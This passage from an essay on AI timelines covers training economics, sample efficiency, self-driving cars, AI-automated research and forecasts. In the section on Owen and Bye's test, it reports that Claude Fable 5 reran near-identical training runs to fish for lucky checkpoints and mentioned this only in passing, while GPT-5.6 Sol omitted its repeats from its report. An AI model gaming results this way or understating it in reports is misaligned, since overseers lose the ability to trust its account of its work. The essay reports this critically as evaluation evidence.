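| Total cost per use, person | $50 | $50 |
| Uses needed to break even | 25 million | 25,000 |

Suppose a new recruit also needs ten hours to learn the firm's task, at $50 an hour. The firm pays $500 for the training and $10,000 for the recruit to do the task 200 times, or $10,500 in total. Running and checking the model 200 times costs $2,000, so the firm would save money if it could train the model for less than $8,500, which is 17 times the cost of training the recruit. Even at a single firm, a model can be a considerably worse learner than a person and still be worth using. But a training cost of $1 million, 2,000 times the recruit's, would be far too high.

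Sample efficiency affects the formula through *F*. If each training example costs the same and the other costs of training are small, a model that needs a tenth as many examples breaks even at a tenth as many uses. Inefficient learning therefore sets a minimum market size below which a task isn't worth teaching.

How much work lies above that minimum depends on how common tasks are. Suppose there are a million kinds of task, each worth the same every time it is done, and that the second most common is done half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. The thousand most common would make up 52% of all work. If developers could afford to teach AI only those, making training ten times cheaper would let them teach it 10,000 kinds of task, covering 68% of work. Another tenfold reduction would raise that to 84%. Real work may follow a quite different pattern, but in this example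 AI can do most of the work while learning very inefficiently, though training would have to become much cheaper for it to do nearly all of it.

### Paying to cover the common tasks

AI companies already spend heavily on expert examples and practice tasks. Patel reports that the suppliers earn billions of dollars a year, and he expects this to reach tens of billions soon. The suppliers advertise for lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research, and people who can turn old documents into polished Word files.

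Developers might be able to afford to teach AI whole occupations, even at a very high cost for each. Spending $1 billion on each of 1,000 occupations would total $1 trillion, less than 2% of what the world's workers earn in a year. But if a million workplaces each had ten tasks unique to them, and each task cost $1 million, the total would be $10 trillion, and most of those tasks would be used far fewer than 25,000 times.

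Yarrow Bouchard, a critic of forecasts that AGI will arrive in the near future, thinks developers will soon be unable to scale up this kind of training much further. Developers had already increased the computing power they used for reinforcement learning by a very large factor. Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that increasing computing power by the same factor again would take five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year.

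That would be a serious obstacle if progress depended only on adding computing power. But Bouchard published the argument in November 2025, and over the next year the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold. Developers evidently found other ways to improve their models, or needed much less extra computing power than Bouchard assumed.

Bouchard also wrote that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, despite having read most of what people have written, but this is no longer true. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s, as Scott Aaronson described on his blog that month. However, few jobs resemble mathematics, where a program can check every attempt.

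### Jobs that offer too little data

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, anticipated much of this dispute in 2020. His *AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes two ways of building capable AI. Under the task-based approach, developers optimise a system for each task separately. Ngo compares this to electricity, a general technology that engineers still had to adapt to each use. Under the generalisation-based approach, a system can handle new tasks with little or no training on them because it reuses what it learned elsewhere.

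People work in the second way. Evolution did not prepare anyone to audit accounts, and almost everything an auditor learned before the age of 18 was about something else. Ngo thinks people can do such work anyway because their skills are very general, especially the ability to see what different situations have in common.

He argued that some jobs, such as running a company, offer too little data to be learned in the first way. A chief executive makes a few large decisions a year, and it may take several years to find out whether one was right. To train a model on the job by trial and reward, a developer would need thousands of companies to practise on, or a simulation that included staff, customers and competitors. A more practical route might be to start with an AI that advises chief executives, and to train its successor on the data it collects. But that data would cover only its clients'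 decisions, and the outcomes would take just as long to emerge.

Ngo described the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, and today's models fall in between. His examples of generalisation were GPT-2 and GPT-3, which learned to predict text and could also do other language tasks. Their successors still get their broad abilities this way, and developers then add training on particular skills. Current AI is therefore more than a collection of separately trained skills, but Ngo's argument depends only on models not yet generalising well enough to manage without the extra training.

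In Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview, Ngo explains why scarce data, varied settings and long projects are difficult for similar reasons. A system can rely on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow field, but not in a year-long project, because no two such projects are alike. He expected AI to beat people at a wide range of tasks lasting an hour or a day before it could do work that takes six months or more, such as starting a company.

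No evidence so far contradicts that expectation. Even the projects in the Remote Labor Index typically take a professional only a day or two and come with a complete brief.

### Rare situations

A common job can still include uncommon situations. Suppose a call centre takes 1,000 calls a day, and each of its 20 operators handles 50. An AI that has learned to handle only the usual problems deals with 950 calls and passes the other 50 to a person. If those 50 take three times as long, the centre needs three operators instead of 20, so the AI has replaced 85% of them without learning anything new.

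This works only if the AI recognises the calls it can't handle, and if the caller can wait. If it can't recognise them, somebody has to listen to all 1,000 calls, and the saving mostly disappears. In surgery, a case may turn out to be unusual halfway through the operation, so a surgeon would have to be in the room throughout. Whether the difficult cases can be separated from the rest therefore matters more than how rare they are.

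Bouchard's strongest argument concerns work that changes. Bouchard calls a skill that cannot adapt "frozen" and argues that it is not what people mean when they say that someone can do a job. The main example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II. After studying recordings of human games, it played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself. In Bouchard's comparison, the program needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as a professional would have had by playing for 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which is an absurdly generous estimate.

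Some leading players suspected that AlphaStar's results levelled off because the top league was small, so the same few hundred people kept playing against it and learned how it played. Bouchard admits that this is anecdotal, but it resembles what happened to OpenAI Five, which lost to members of the public within days of its release. Bouchard expects such a program might win a match of five games in one sitting but would lose a series of 100 games over a month, because only the human would still be learning.

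Nearly all occupations do change in this way, as Bouchard thinks, but at very different speeds. Tax rules usually change on dates known in advance, and AI companies release new models every few months, so a developer can train the next model on the new rules or supply them as text. A fraudster who discovers what a bank's software looks for may change tactics the same afternoon. Slow learning is a much greater handicap in detecting fraud than in applying tax rules, and it is worse still in negotiation, where an opponent can change tactics mid-conversation.

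### Knowledge that belongs to one workplace

Patel's objection is about ordinary days at work more than unusual ones. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes a dinner at which a biologist said her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that".

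Patel thought the researcher had missed the point. Her laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, so a developer would need to train a model for that laboratory, and again for each new small task there. Employers value people because they learn such tasks from a few comments and some practice. Patel believes that workers do a hundred things a day that require judgement and knowledge acquired on the job, and that these differ between people and from day to day. He concluded that developers could not automate even a single job by training a fixed set of skills in advance.

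The cost formula supports Patel on the macrophages, because a task that one laboratory does a few hundred times will not repay $1 million of training. His conclusion about whole jobs is too strong, though, because an office can rearrange its work, as the call centre did, so that a few people handle whatever the model hasn't learned. Six months later he was more cautious, writing that how much unfamiliar thinking office workers have to do is a question about jobs more than about AI, and that the answer differs between jobs. He considers software engineering one of the less predictable kinds of work, and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in mid-2026.

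Patel also argued that AI companies would not pay to teach their models Excel and web browsing if they expected the models to learn on the job soon. This doesn't quite follow, because a company that expected to have a model that learns well in three years might still want to sell a useful product now. Already having common skills would also save time even for a model that learns well, as Patel partly concedes.

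### Notes, long contexts and many copies

The most direct reply to Patel is that a model can read about a workplace without further training. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, described the kind of continual learning Patel wants as "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". On this view, a model already learns quickly from material in its context, and developers mainly need to supply the right documents, past work and corrections.

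This greatly reduces the cost. If a firm's procedures, past cases and corrections run to 300,000 words, or about 400,000 tokens, a model could read them all for $4 at GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $10 per million tokens, provided they fitted into the context window. Reading them afresh for each of the firm's 200 tasks would cost $800, well below the $8,500 at which AI broke even with a person. The biologist could likewise show a model some labelled slides from her laboratory. Training costs $5,000 per use in the example, so a $4 method is worth having even if it works less well.

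Relying on notes may also work less well, because nobody writes down everything about a workplace, and much of what an experienced nurse or carpenter knows can't be written down. Even when the notes are complete, reading about a skill is different from practising it. Astra learned ARC Prize's games within a session, but those games take minutes, while a job takes years.

Patel tried this approach in his own work. He wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site (2025) that by June 2025 he had probably spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools to help produce his podcast, and still found it hard to get ordinary human-like labour from the models. Models have improved considerably since then, so his difficulties are weaker evidence of what a model could do in late 2026.

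Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever agrees with Patel that continual learning is a major bottleneck, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been more optimistic. Patel expects companies to solve the problem gradually. GPT-3 showed in 2020 that models could learn from examples in their context, and developers have been improving that ability since.

An unnamed commenter on Patel's December essay went further, arguing that a person should be compared with all the copies of a model together. Suppose a person needs 1,000 hours of experience to learn a job and the model needs a million. If 10,000 copies are already doing similar work and pool what they learn, they would collect a million hours of experience in 100 hours. The model would then learn the job in a tenth of the time the person takes, despite needing 1,000 times as much experience.

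The calculation is correct, but it depends on having 10,000 similar jobs and permission to pool the data. A single copy working as a bookkeeper at one small firm would need 500 years of full-time work to collect a million hours. The commenter gives war as an exception, because nobody can send a thousand copies to fight a thousand different wars. Bouchard gives more ordinary examples: therapists record few of their sessions, for good privacy reasons, companies negotiate deals in private, and a factory may use a machine that hardly anybody has filmed.

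Developers could test how well models learn to work in a new workplace. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes a trial lasting several days. A judge trains either an AI or a skilled professional for a job, such as taking calls in a call centre, and then has them do it with continuing feedback. Like Benjamin Mann's much longer trial period, this would show whether the AI got better at the work.

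### Driving

Driving is a good test of both sides because it is one of the most common tasks and people learn it quickly. Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* puts the figure at up to 100 hours, and contrasts this with the millions of hours logged by Waymo's driverless cars. In 2018, Waymo's *Learning to drive beyond pure imitation* reported that the company already had millions of miles of expert driving that a network could learn from.

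By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel. At an average of 20 miles an hour, that is 13.5 million hours, or 675,000 times the teenager's 20 hours. Patel adds that even counting everything a 16-year-old has learned about how objects move, Waymo and Tesla have needed a thousand to ten thousand times as much data. The gap is very large on any count, but Waymo's driverless miles alone are too few to support Patel's figure, since 13.5 million hours is only about 140 times the waking life of a 16-year-old. Reaching his figure would require adding simulated driving or the recordings that Tesla collects from its customers.

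Self-driving cars work even though they learn far less efficiently than people. In November 2026, according to Fortune, Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. The company's own analysis of 270 million miles driven by its cars found 82% fewer crashes involving injury than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo chose the comparison and also chooses where its cars go, both of which could bias the result in its favour, but the difference is large and so is the sample. If the figure is even roughly right, a system can learn thousands of times less efficiently than a teenager and still become a safer driver.

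Safety is only part of a driver's job, however, because a driver also has to complete trips. Several of Waymo's cars drove into a construction closure on a California freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. On 11 November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars kept operating on city streets.

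A teenager with 20 hours of practice would probably have stopped behind the police cars. They might never have seen a freeway closure, but they know what police are for. Waymo's cars did well where they had plenty of experience and badly in a rare situation, as Bouchard's argument predicts. Several of them made the same mistake, which is a disadvantage of copying one system to every car, since all the copies share its weaknesses, while human drivers' weaknesses vary. Waymo can also copy a correction to every car, but only after finding one. By 30 November, Carscoops reported, the company had issued two safety recalls and had no fix yet for one of them.

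Waymo also still relies on people. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work until 2022, said in October 2025 that driverless cars depend on elaborate centres of remote staff, so companies have partly moved the driver out of passengers' sight. If one remote worker can look after many cars, this is like the call centre with three operators. A car in a city can usually stop and wait for help, but stopping on a freeway is dangerous, so the difficult cases there are much harder to separate from the easy ones.

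The cost formula applies here too, and even for driving, spreading the development cost works only on a very large scale. Half a million rides a week is 26 million a year. If Waymo's system had cost $20 billion to develop, a figure invented for illustration, and the company gave rides at that rate for ten years, development would add $77 to each ride, more than most city taxi fares. With ten times as many rides, it would add $7.70.

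### Which kinds of work the argument covers

The claim that developers can pay once and copy the result is well supported. All of Waymo's cars benefit from the same development, and all of a model's customers use the same parameters. Anthropic's revenue also suggests that customers highly value skills that are common enough to train for. In December 2025, Patel took AI companies' low revenue as evidence that their models lacked essential abilities. He put that revenue four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn. Anthropic's revenue alone has since come within a factor of several hundred of those earnings without any breakthrough in sample efficiency, though much of it comes from tools that help workers rather than replace them.

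The claim that training can cover common tasks is strongest where developers can get many examples and check the results easily, as in programming. It is weaker for psychotherapy, where the work is common but the sessions are private. The least tested claim is that most paid work consists of common tasks, because the main tests of office work provide the context that an employee would have to pick up. If most local knowledge can be written down, notes and long context windows may be enough for a large share of office jobs. Employers could probably write down most of the local knowledge a payroll clerk needs, but they could not do so for a chief executive or a senior diplomat.

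Physical jobs are the hardest for AI to do without learning as efficiently as people. Patel points out that a person can learn to operate a robot arm by remote control within hours, so the machinery is already good enough for much useful work. Yet millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not been enough to teach AI to do complex, open-ended tasks with the same robots. Because homes differ, developers have had to collect recordings from large numbers of them to teach a robot to fold laundry or pick up dishes. Driving shows that a company can overcome this problem for one manual job, given many years and enough customers, but roads are at least built to common standards. Plumbers work in buildings that other people have altered for a century, so a developer would need an enormous number of examples to cover plumbing.

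## Whether one would bring the other, and how soon each is expected

A machine that could learn plumbing from as few examples as an apprentice needs would make that enormous collection of recordings unnecessary. Nobody knows how to build one, but a model trained to do AI research might work it out. AI companies have reason to spend almost any amount on training such a model, even if the training is inefficient. The model might then use the more efficient way of learning to master other jobs. In that case, automating one occupation, AI research, would lead to AI that meets the sample-efficiency definition. The opposite order is also possible, because a machine that learned as quickly as people do could learn their jobs.

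### From automated research to efficient learning

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could change the world, makes the case for the first order. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues in four steps:

1. Developers train AI until it matches people at AI research, although it still needs far more data than a person to learn anything new.
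2. AI then improves AI software faster and faster inside a data centre, with little increase in computing power. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion.
3. One of the improvements is a way of learning at least as sample-efficient as a person's.
4. AI companies use it to teach AI the rest of the economy's jobs, with about as many examples of each job as a human trainee needs.

In the first step, AI matches people when a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers, if those researchers had no AI developed after 2020. AI could reach this point even if each AI still needed a lot of practice to learn, because the company would have a huge number of them, all fast and well-read.

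Forethought describes several ways to achieve the third step. AI might invent a better method of training networks from scratch, or a completely different kind of system. It might learn to generate practice material from a small amount of real data. Or it might improve in-context learning, which is already far more efficient than training and has let GPT-6 Astra learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people. Forethought thinks the last route would require models to keep a record of their internal "thoughts" as well as their words, so that they could build up new concepts over months on the job.

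For the fourth step, Forethought imagines 1,000 people in each occupation recording their screens and wearing cameras for four months. This would give AI more than 300 years' experience of each job, or about eight careers. An efficient learner could manage with that, though today's models would need much more. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion.

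The first step, automating AI research, may be the weakest. Forethought accepts that a shortage of data could significantly delay it. There is plenty of code to learn from but little record of how good researchers decide what to try next, so companies may have to record their own staff or build practice tasks for most parts of the job.

The argument could also fail at the second step for lack of computing power. Some improvements to learning methods only work well in larger training runs, and in a software explosion the supply of chips hardly grows. Forethought says this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion", but sets the problem aside because it is a shortage of computing power rather than data. That is reasonable in an essay about data, but it makes the title's claim weaker than it seems.

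### Why a way of learning might transfer

Even if AI invented an efficient way to learn, it would have developed the method mostly on programming, mathematics and other tasks that a computer can check. A sceptic might doubt that the method would work in a hospital, since models often do badly on tasks unlike those they were trained on.

Forethought answers that this objection confuses a trained network with the method that trained it. AlphaZero's method can master both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess is useless at Go. Researchers designed the Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to process text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Similarly, human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory.

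These examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it will be equally efficient there. When Google researchers applied the Transformer to images in 2020, it did worse than older designs after training on about a million pictures, and overtook them only with far more. The older designs had a built-in assumption that neighbouring parts of a picture belong together, which the Transformer had to learn. As Chollet argues, efficient learners depend on such assumptions. A method developed on code might come to depend on the assumption that feedback is quick and exact, as it is when a program either runs or crashes. That assumption would be false in medicine, where a patient may get better for reasons unrelated to the treatment.

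The human example is also weaker than it looks. People invented string theory and accountancy, so it's no surprise that people can learn them. Fields that human minds are badly suited to, such as navigation in four dimensions, never became common occupations.

But AI companies, unlike evolution, could test whether a method transfers before relying on it. Forethought suggests developing a method on coding and mathematics, then trying it on the video game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and "byzantine government IT systems". If an AI using the method learned all of these quickly, the method would probably not depend on some peculiarity of code. The companies could then try it on a few physical jobs. This is a good plan, but physical trials take longer, and the companies would need many rounds of them if the first methods failed.

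### Techniques that nobody has written about

Inventing new techniques could make AI temporarily worse at research. Today's models understand the Transformer well because people have written millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that explain or use it. A technique that AI invented next year would have no such literature. A person could learn it from one good paper, but an AI that learns inefficiently might need thousands of varied examples. AI might therefore match human researchers at using existing techniques but fall behind them at using techniques it invented. Forethought calls this setback the "paradigm tax".

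AI could write the missing tutorials itself, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing. Forethought expects this extra work to slow progress but not to stop it from accelerating. Suppose three generations of AI would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months to develop. If the extra work makes each take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so each still takes less time than the last.

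This depends on the extra work staying roughly proportional. If it instead doubled each time, from 3 months to 6 and then 12, because every new set of techniques was further from anything people have written about, the three generations would take 15, 12 and 15 months, and the acceleration would stop. Forethought argues for the milder assumption because learning methods would also improve, until AI could learn a new technique from a single description and the extra work disappeared.

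High-quality examples would also become harder to obtain. Companies now pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but no expert can show a model how to do research better than any human does. To get past human level, AI would have to construct its own examples, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a very long time and then training on the result. Forethought would be surprised if these data problems together made the explosion take more than twice as long.

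### Attempts to have AI invent a training method

The research institute Epoch AI has tested something close to the third step. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked whether models could invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. That technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

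Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but its technique made training much slower. With equal training time, it achieved 15%, and it seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from lucky results. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out of its own. A company that relied on such researchers would have to check everything they claimed.

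The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the technique, without mentioning its source, but still did worse than the paper's original result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique but stopped after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Owen and Bye gave it the full text of the paper.

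These last results are some direct evidence of a paradigm tax, because models struggled with a technique that few people had yet written about, even with a description of it. But the results come from only one technique, and other obstacles, such as poor execution of experiments, could explain them.

### Choosing experiments better than experts

AI did much better on a test that separates choosing experiments from carrying them out. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) consists of eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed coding agent did the programming. The 24 human experts used the same agent. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor.

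Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing a model needed to match a human result. If the best expert on a task reached a score after 40 hours and the model reached it after 20, the model was twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

This is a kind of learning efficiency, with experiments in place of the moves in a game. Models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. If the recent pace continued for another year, the best model would be about 37 times as efficient as the experts. That estimate is very uncertain, because the interval for the recent doubling time, 1.7 to 5 months, gives a range of about 12 to 300 times.

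Models were getting to a good result sooner, but the quality of their final results improved much more slowly. It doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no sign of acceleration.

The tasks also gave models a quick and accurate score for each attempt, which real researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks, and the experts always had scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model compares with them. But the drop suggests that good judgement about experiments depends partly on seeing their results immediately.

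### Recombining old ideas

The two tests are compatible, because one requires a new technique and the other mostly rewards skilful use of known ones. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the solutions that models submitted and found no component that was new to the literature. A further search of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs also found none.

Other studies have had similar results. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examined 252 solutions to AI research tasks and judged only three to be novel. The company Prime Intellect ran a series of autonomous research projects without internet access, and every winning ingredient resembled something already in the literature.

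The human experts in TasteVal didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined existing components, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% changed a component. Forty hours on one processor may be too little time and computing power to invent something, so the lack of inventions from models is weaker evidence that they can't invent than it seems.

Efficient learning may not require an invention either. Kim and colleagues got about five times as much out of the same text with two methods that are decades old. An AI that only recombined known techniques, but did so faster and more cheaply than people, could find many more gains of that size. If Dwarkesh Patel is right that human learning follows a different scaling curve, such gains would run out well before models learned as efficiently as people, and AI would need a new idea. AI can produce new ideas in mathematics, as its recent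 proofs of long-open conjectures show. But new training methods are harder to test than proofs, which a program can check within hours. Training methods need expensive trials, and a promising result in a small trial may disappear in a larger one.

### From efficient learning to most jobs

Ilya Sutskever expects efficient learning to come first. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he described releasing a system that learns as well as a person and having copies of it learn different occupations, with a period of trial and error in each. He thought making current models a hundred times larger would make a difference but not transform what they could do, so someone would first have to discover how to build such a learner.

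A system that learns from few examples could learn office work without any further discovery. But several practical obstacles could keep it from replacing most workers for years.

The simplest reason a system that learns from few examples might not replace human workers right away is its running cost. If the system cost $300 an hour to run and a human worker cost $30, nobody would use it for ordinary work. If its cost halved every year, it would match the worker's after a little over three years. A company might still use it from the start for jobs where speed or scarce knowledge was worth the money, such as AI research.

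However intelligent an AI was, it would also need robots to do physical jobs. Suppose factories built 10 million capable robots in the first year and doubled their output each year. The total would not pass a billion until the seventh year, and more than three billion people work for a living. Robots could work longer hours than people, though, and production might grow faster if robots built other robots.

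Law and trust could delay replacement too. California banned driverless Waymo cars from freeways even though they could already drive themselves, and governments could also require a human doctor to sign prescriptions. Sutskever expected countries with looser rules to grow faster, which would put pressure on the others.

The learner would also need permission to watch people work. Forethought points out that businesses usually refuse to let AI companies train on their data, because the resulting model could help their competitors. An AI company could protect each firm's secrets by offering it a private copy whose knowledge never leaves the firm, but each copy could then learn from only one workplace. Employees may also be reluctant to train their replacements. Forethought expects competition to overcome most of this resistance, since a firm that held out would face rivals with much lower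 costs. That seems right for software companies, but less so for courts, schools and public hospitals, which rarely go out of business.

### Forecasts based on work

The best-known forecasts for the labour definition come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median date by which machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047. For every occupation, it was 2116. When researchers were asked the same questions a year earlier, the dates were 2060 and 2164.

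In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop up to that year, published much shorter forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

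Their main evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the speed of progress by about 1.7. In their own forecasting model, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

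Such a surprise is a good reason to change a forecast, but the measurement is rough. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI's share of the acceleration were the same, its contribution at the low end would be only about 1.2 times. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

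The choice of method matters almost as much. When Lifland and colleagues used the figure of 1.7 in their main model, its median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Extrapolating from AI company staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028 instead. In what they call a naive extrapolation, Jaffe and Sherburn put the growth rate from TasteVal into an earlier version of the group's model, which brought its median date for superintelligence forward from mid-2030 to late 2028.

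### Forecasts based on learning

Forecasts for the sample-efficiency definition are rarer and less formal. In August 2025, François Chollet told Patel that he had shortened his forecast for AGI from about ten years to about five, which would put it around 2030, because new reasoning models could adapt to unfamiliar problems in a way earlier ones could not. Three months later, Sutskever predicted that a system able to learn as well as a person was 5 to 20 years away.

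Patel has made forecasts of both kinds. In June 2025 he put even odds on AI being able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing up missing receipts, by 2028. He put even odds on AI learning any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work** | | | |
| Grace and colleagues' survey | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (median) |
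| Grace and colleagues' survey | 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 (median) |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI does a small firm's taxes unaided | 2028 (even odds) |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI outperforms a team of the best human AI researchers | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
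| **Learning** | | | |
| Patel | June 2025 | AI learns any white-collar job as easily as a person | 2032 (even odds) |
| Chollet | August 2025 | AGI | About 2030 |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | AI learns as well as a person | 2030–2045 |

All three learning forecasts are from 2025, before Astra outperformed people at learning ARC Prize's games. Patel, at least, has since changed his mind. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by November 2026 he expected superintelligence by 2030. A superintelligence would presumably learn an office job at least as easily as a person does, so he must also have moved his 2032 date earlier.

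Some questions on the public forecasting site Metaculus have criteria that cover both work and learning. In one, opened in 2020, users forecast when a "weakly general" AI will appear. A single system has to pass a Turing test, do well on a test of language understanding, and score in the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. It must also explore every room in the first level of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play. Its training data must include fewer than ten SAT papers. A model trained on the web would almost certainly fail this last condition, even if it answered every SAT question correctly.

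A harder Metaculus question drops these limits on experience. It requires a system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, answer exam questions in dozens of subjects, write programs, and assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Software that could do most office work would still fail if it weren't connected to robot hands good enough to assemble the car.

### Differences of wording and differences of belief

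In the 2023 survey, changing "task" to "occupation" moved the median forecast by 69 years. Differences in beliefs about AI can explain little of that gap, since both forecasts came from the same group of researchers at the same time. The median for tasks moved by only 13 years from the 2022 survey to the 2023 one, although ChatGPT was released in between. The median for occupations moved by 48 years over the same period, which suggests that researchers had no firm opinion about events so far away.

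Differences in wording explain less of the gap between the survey's date of 2047 and the AI Futures Project's forecast, because both concern AI that is better than people at virtually everything. The survey question also requires machines to be cheaper than people and includes physical tasks, which might account for several years of the gap. The rest seems to come from three years of rapid progress and from different beliefs about whether AI will accelerate its own development.

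Sutskever and Yarrow Bouchard disagree about how soon to expect AGI, and changing the definition would not settle their disagreement. Both think that models generalise poorly, that making them larger will not fix this, and that AGI therefore depends on solving open research problems. Sutskever was confident enough to found a company to solve them, and expects success within 20 years. Bouchard thinks AGI is unlikely any time soon, because nobody can tell from a trend when an unsolved problem will be solved.

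Some forecasts that seem to conflict could be parts of one sequence. If a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027, invented an efficient way to learn in 2028, and used it to learn most jobs in competitive industries by 2029, then Forethought's argument and the group's date for research would both be right, and Chollet's forecast would be about a year late. But if each step had a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, the whole sequence would have only about a 22% chance.

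### How accurate past forecasts have been

None of these dates has arrived, so we can judge the forecasters only by how well they predicted smaller things. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

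Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, about 28 years early.

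These errors are a reason to expect AI to do well on new tests sooner than most people think. They are a weaker reason to expect it to replace workers sooner, because most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output. Mathematics may also be unrepresentative, because models can practise it endlessly and check the answers. Todd did not score any forecasts of how efficiently AI learns.

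In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, *AI 2027*. They found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. The scenario had AI advancing from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario was too fast but still more accurate than most forecasts from early 2025.

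The group's dates have nevertheless moved back and forth. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its members, had a median date for AGI of 2027 in January 2025, but by August 2025 he had moved it to the end of 2029. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported hardly any change in the forecasts, and three months later the group moved its date for AI researchers to 2027. The milestones differ slightly, but even a forecaster who follows the evidence closely can change a date by a year or more within a few months.
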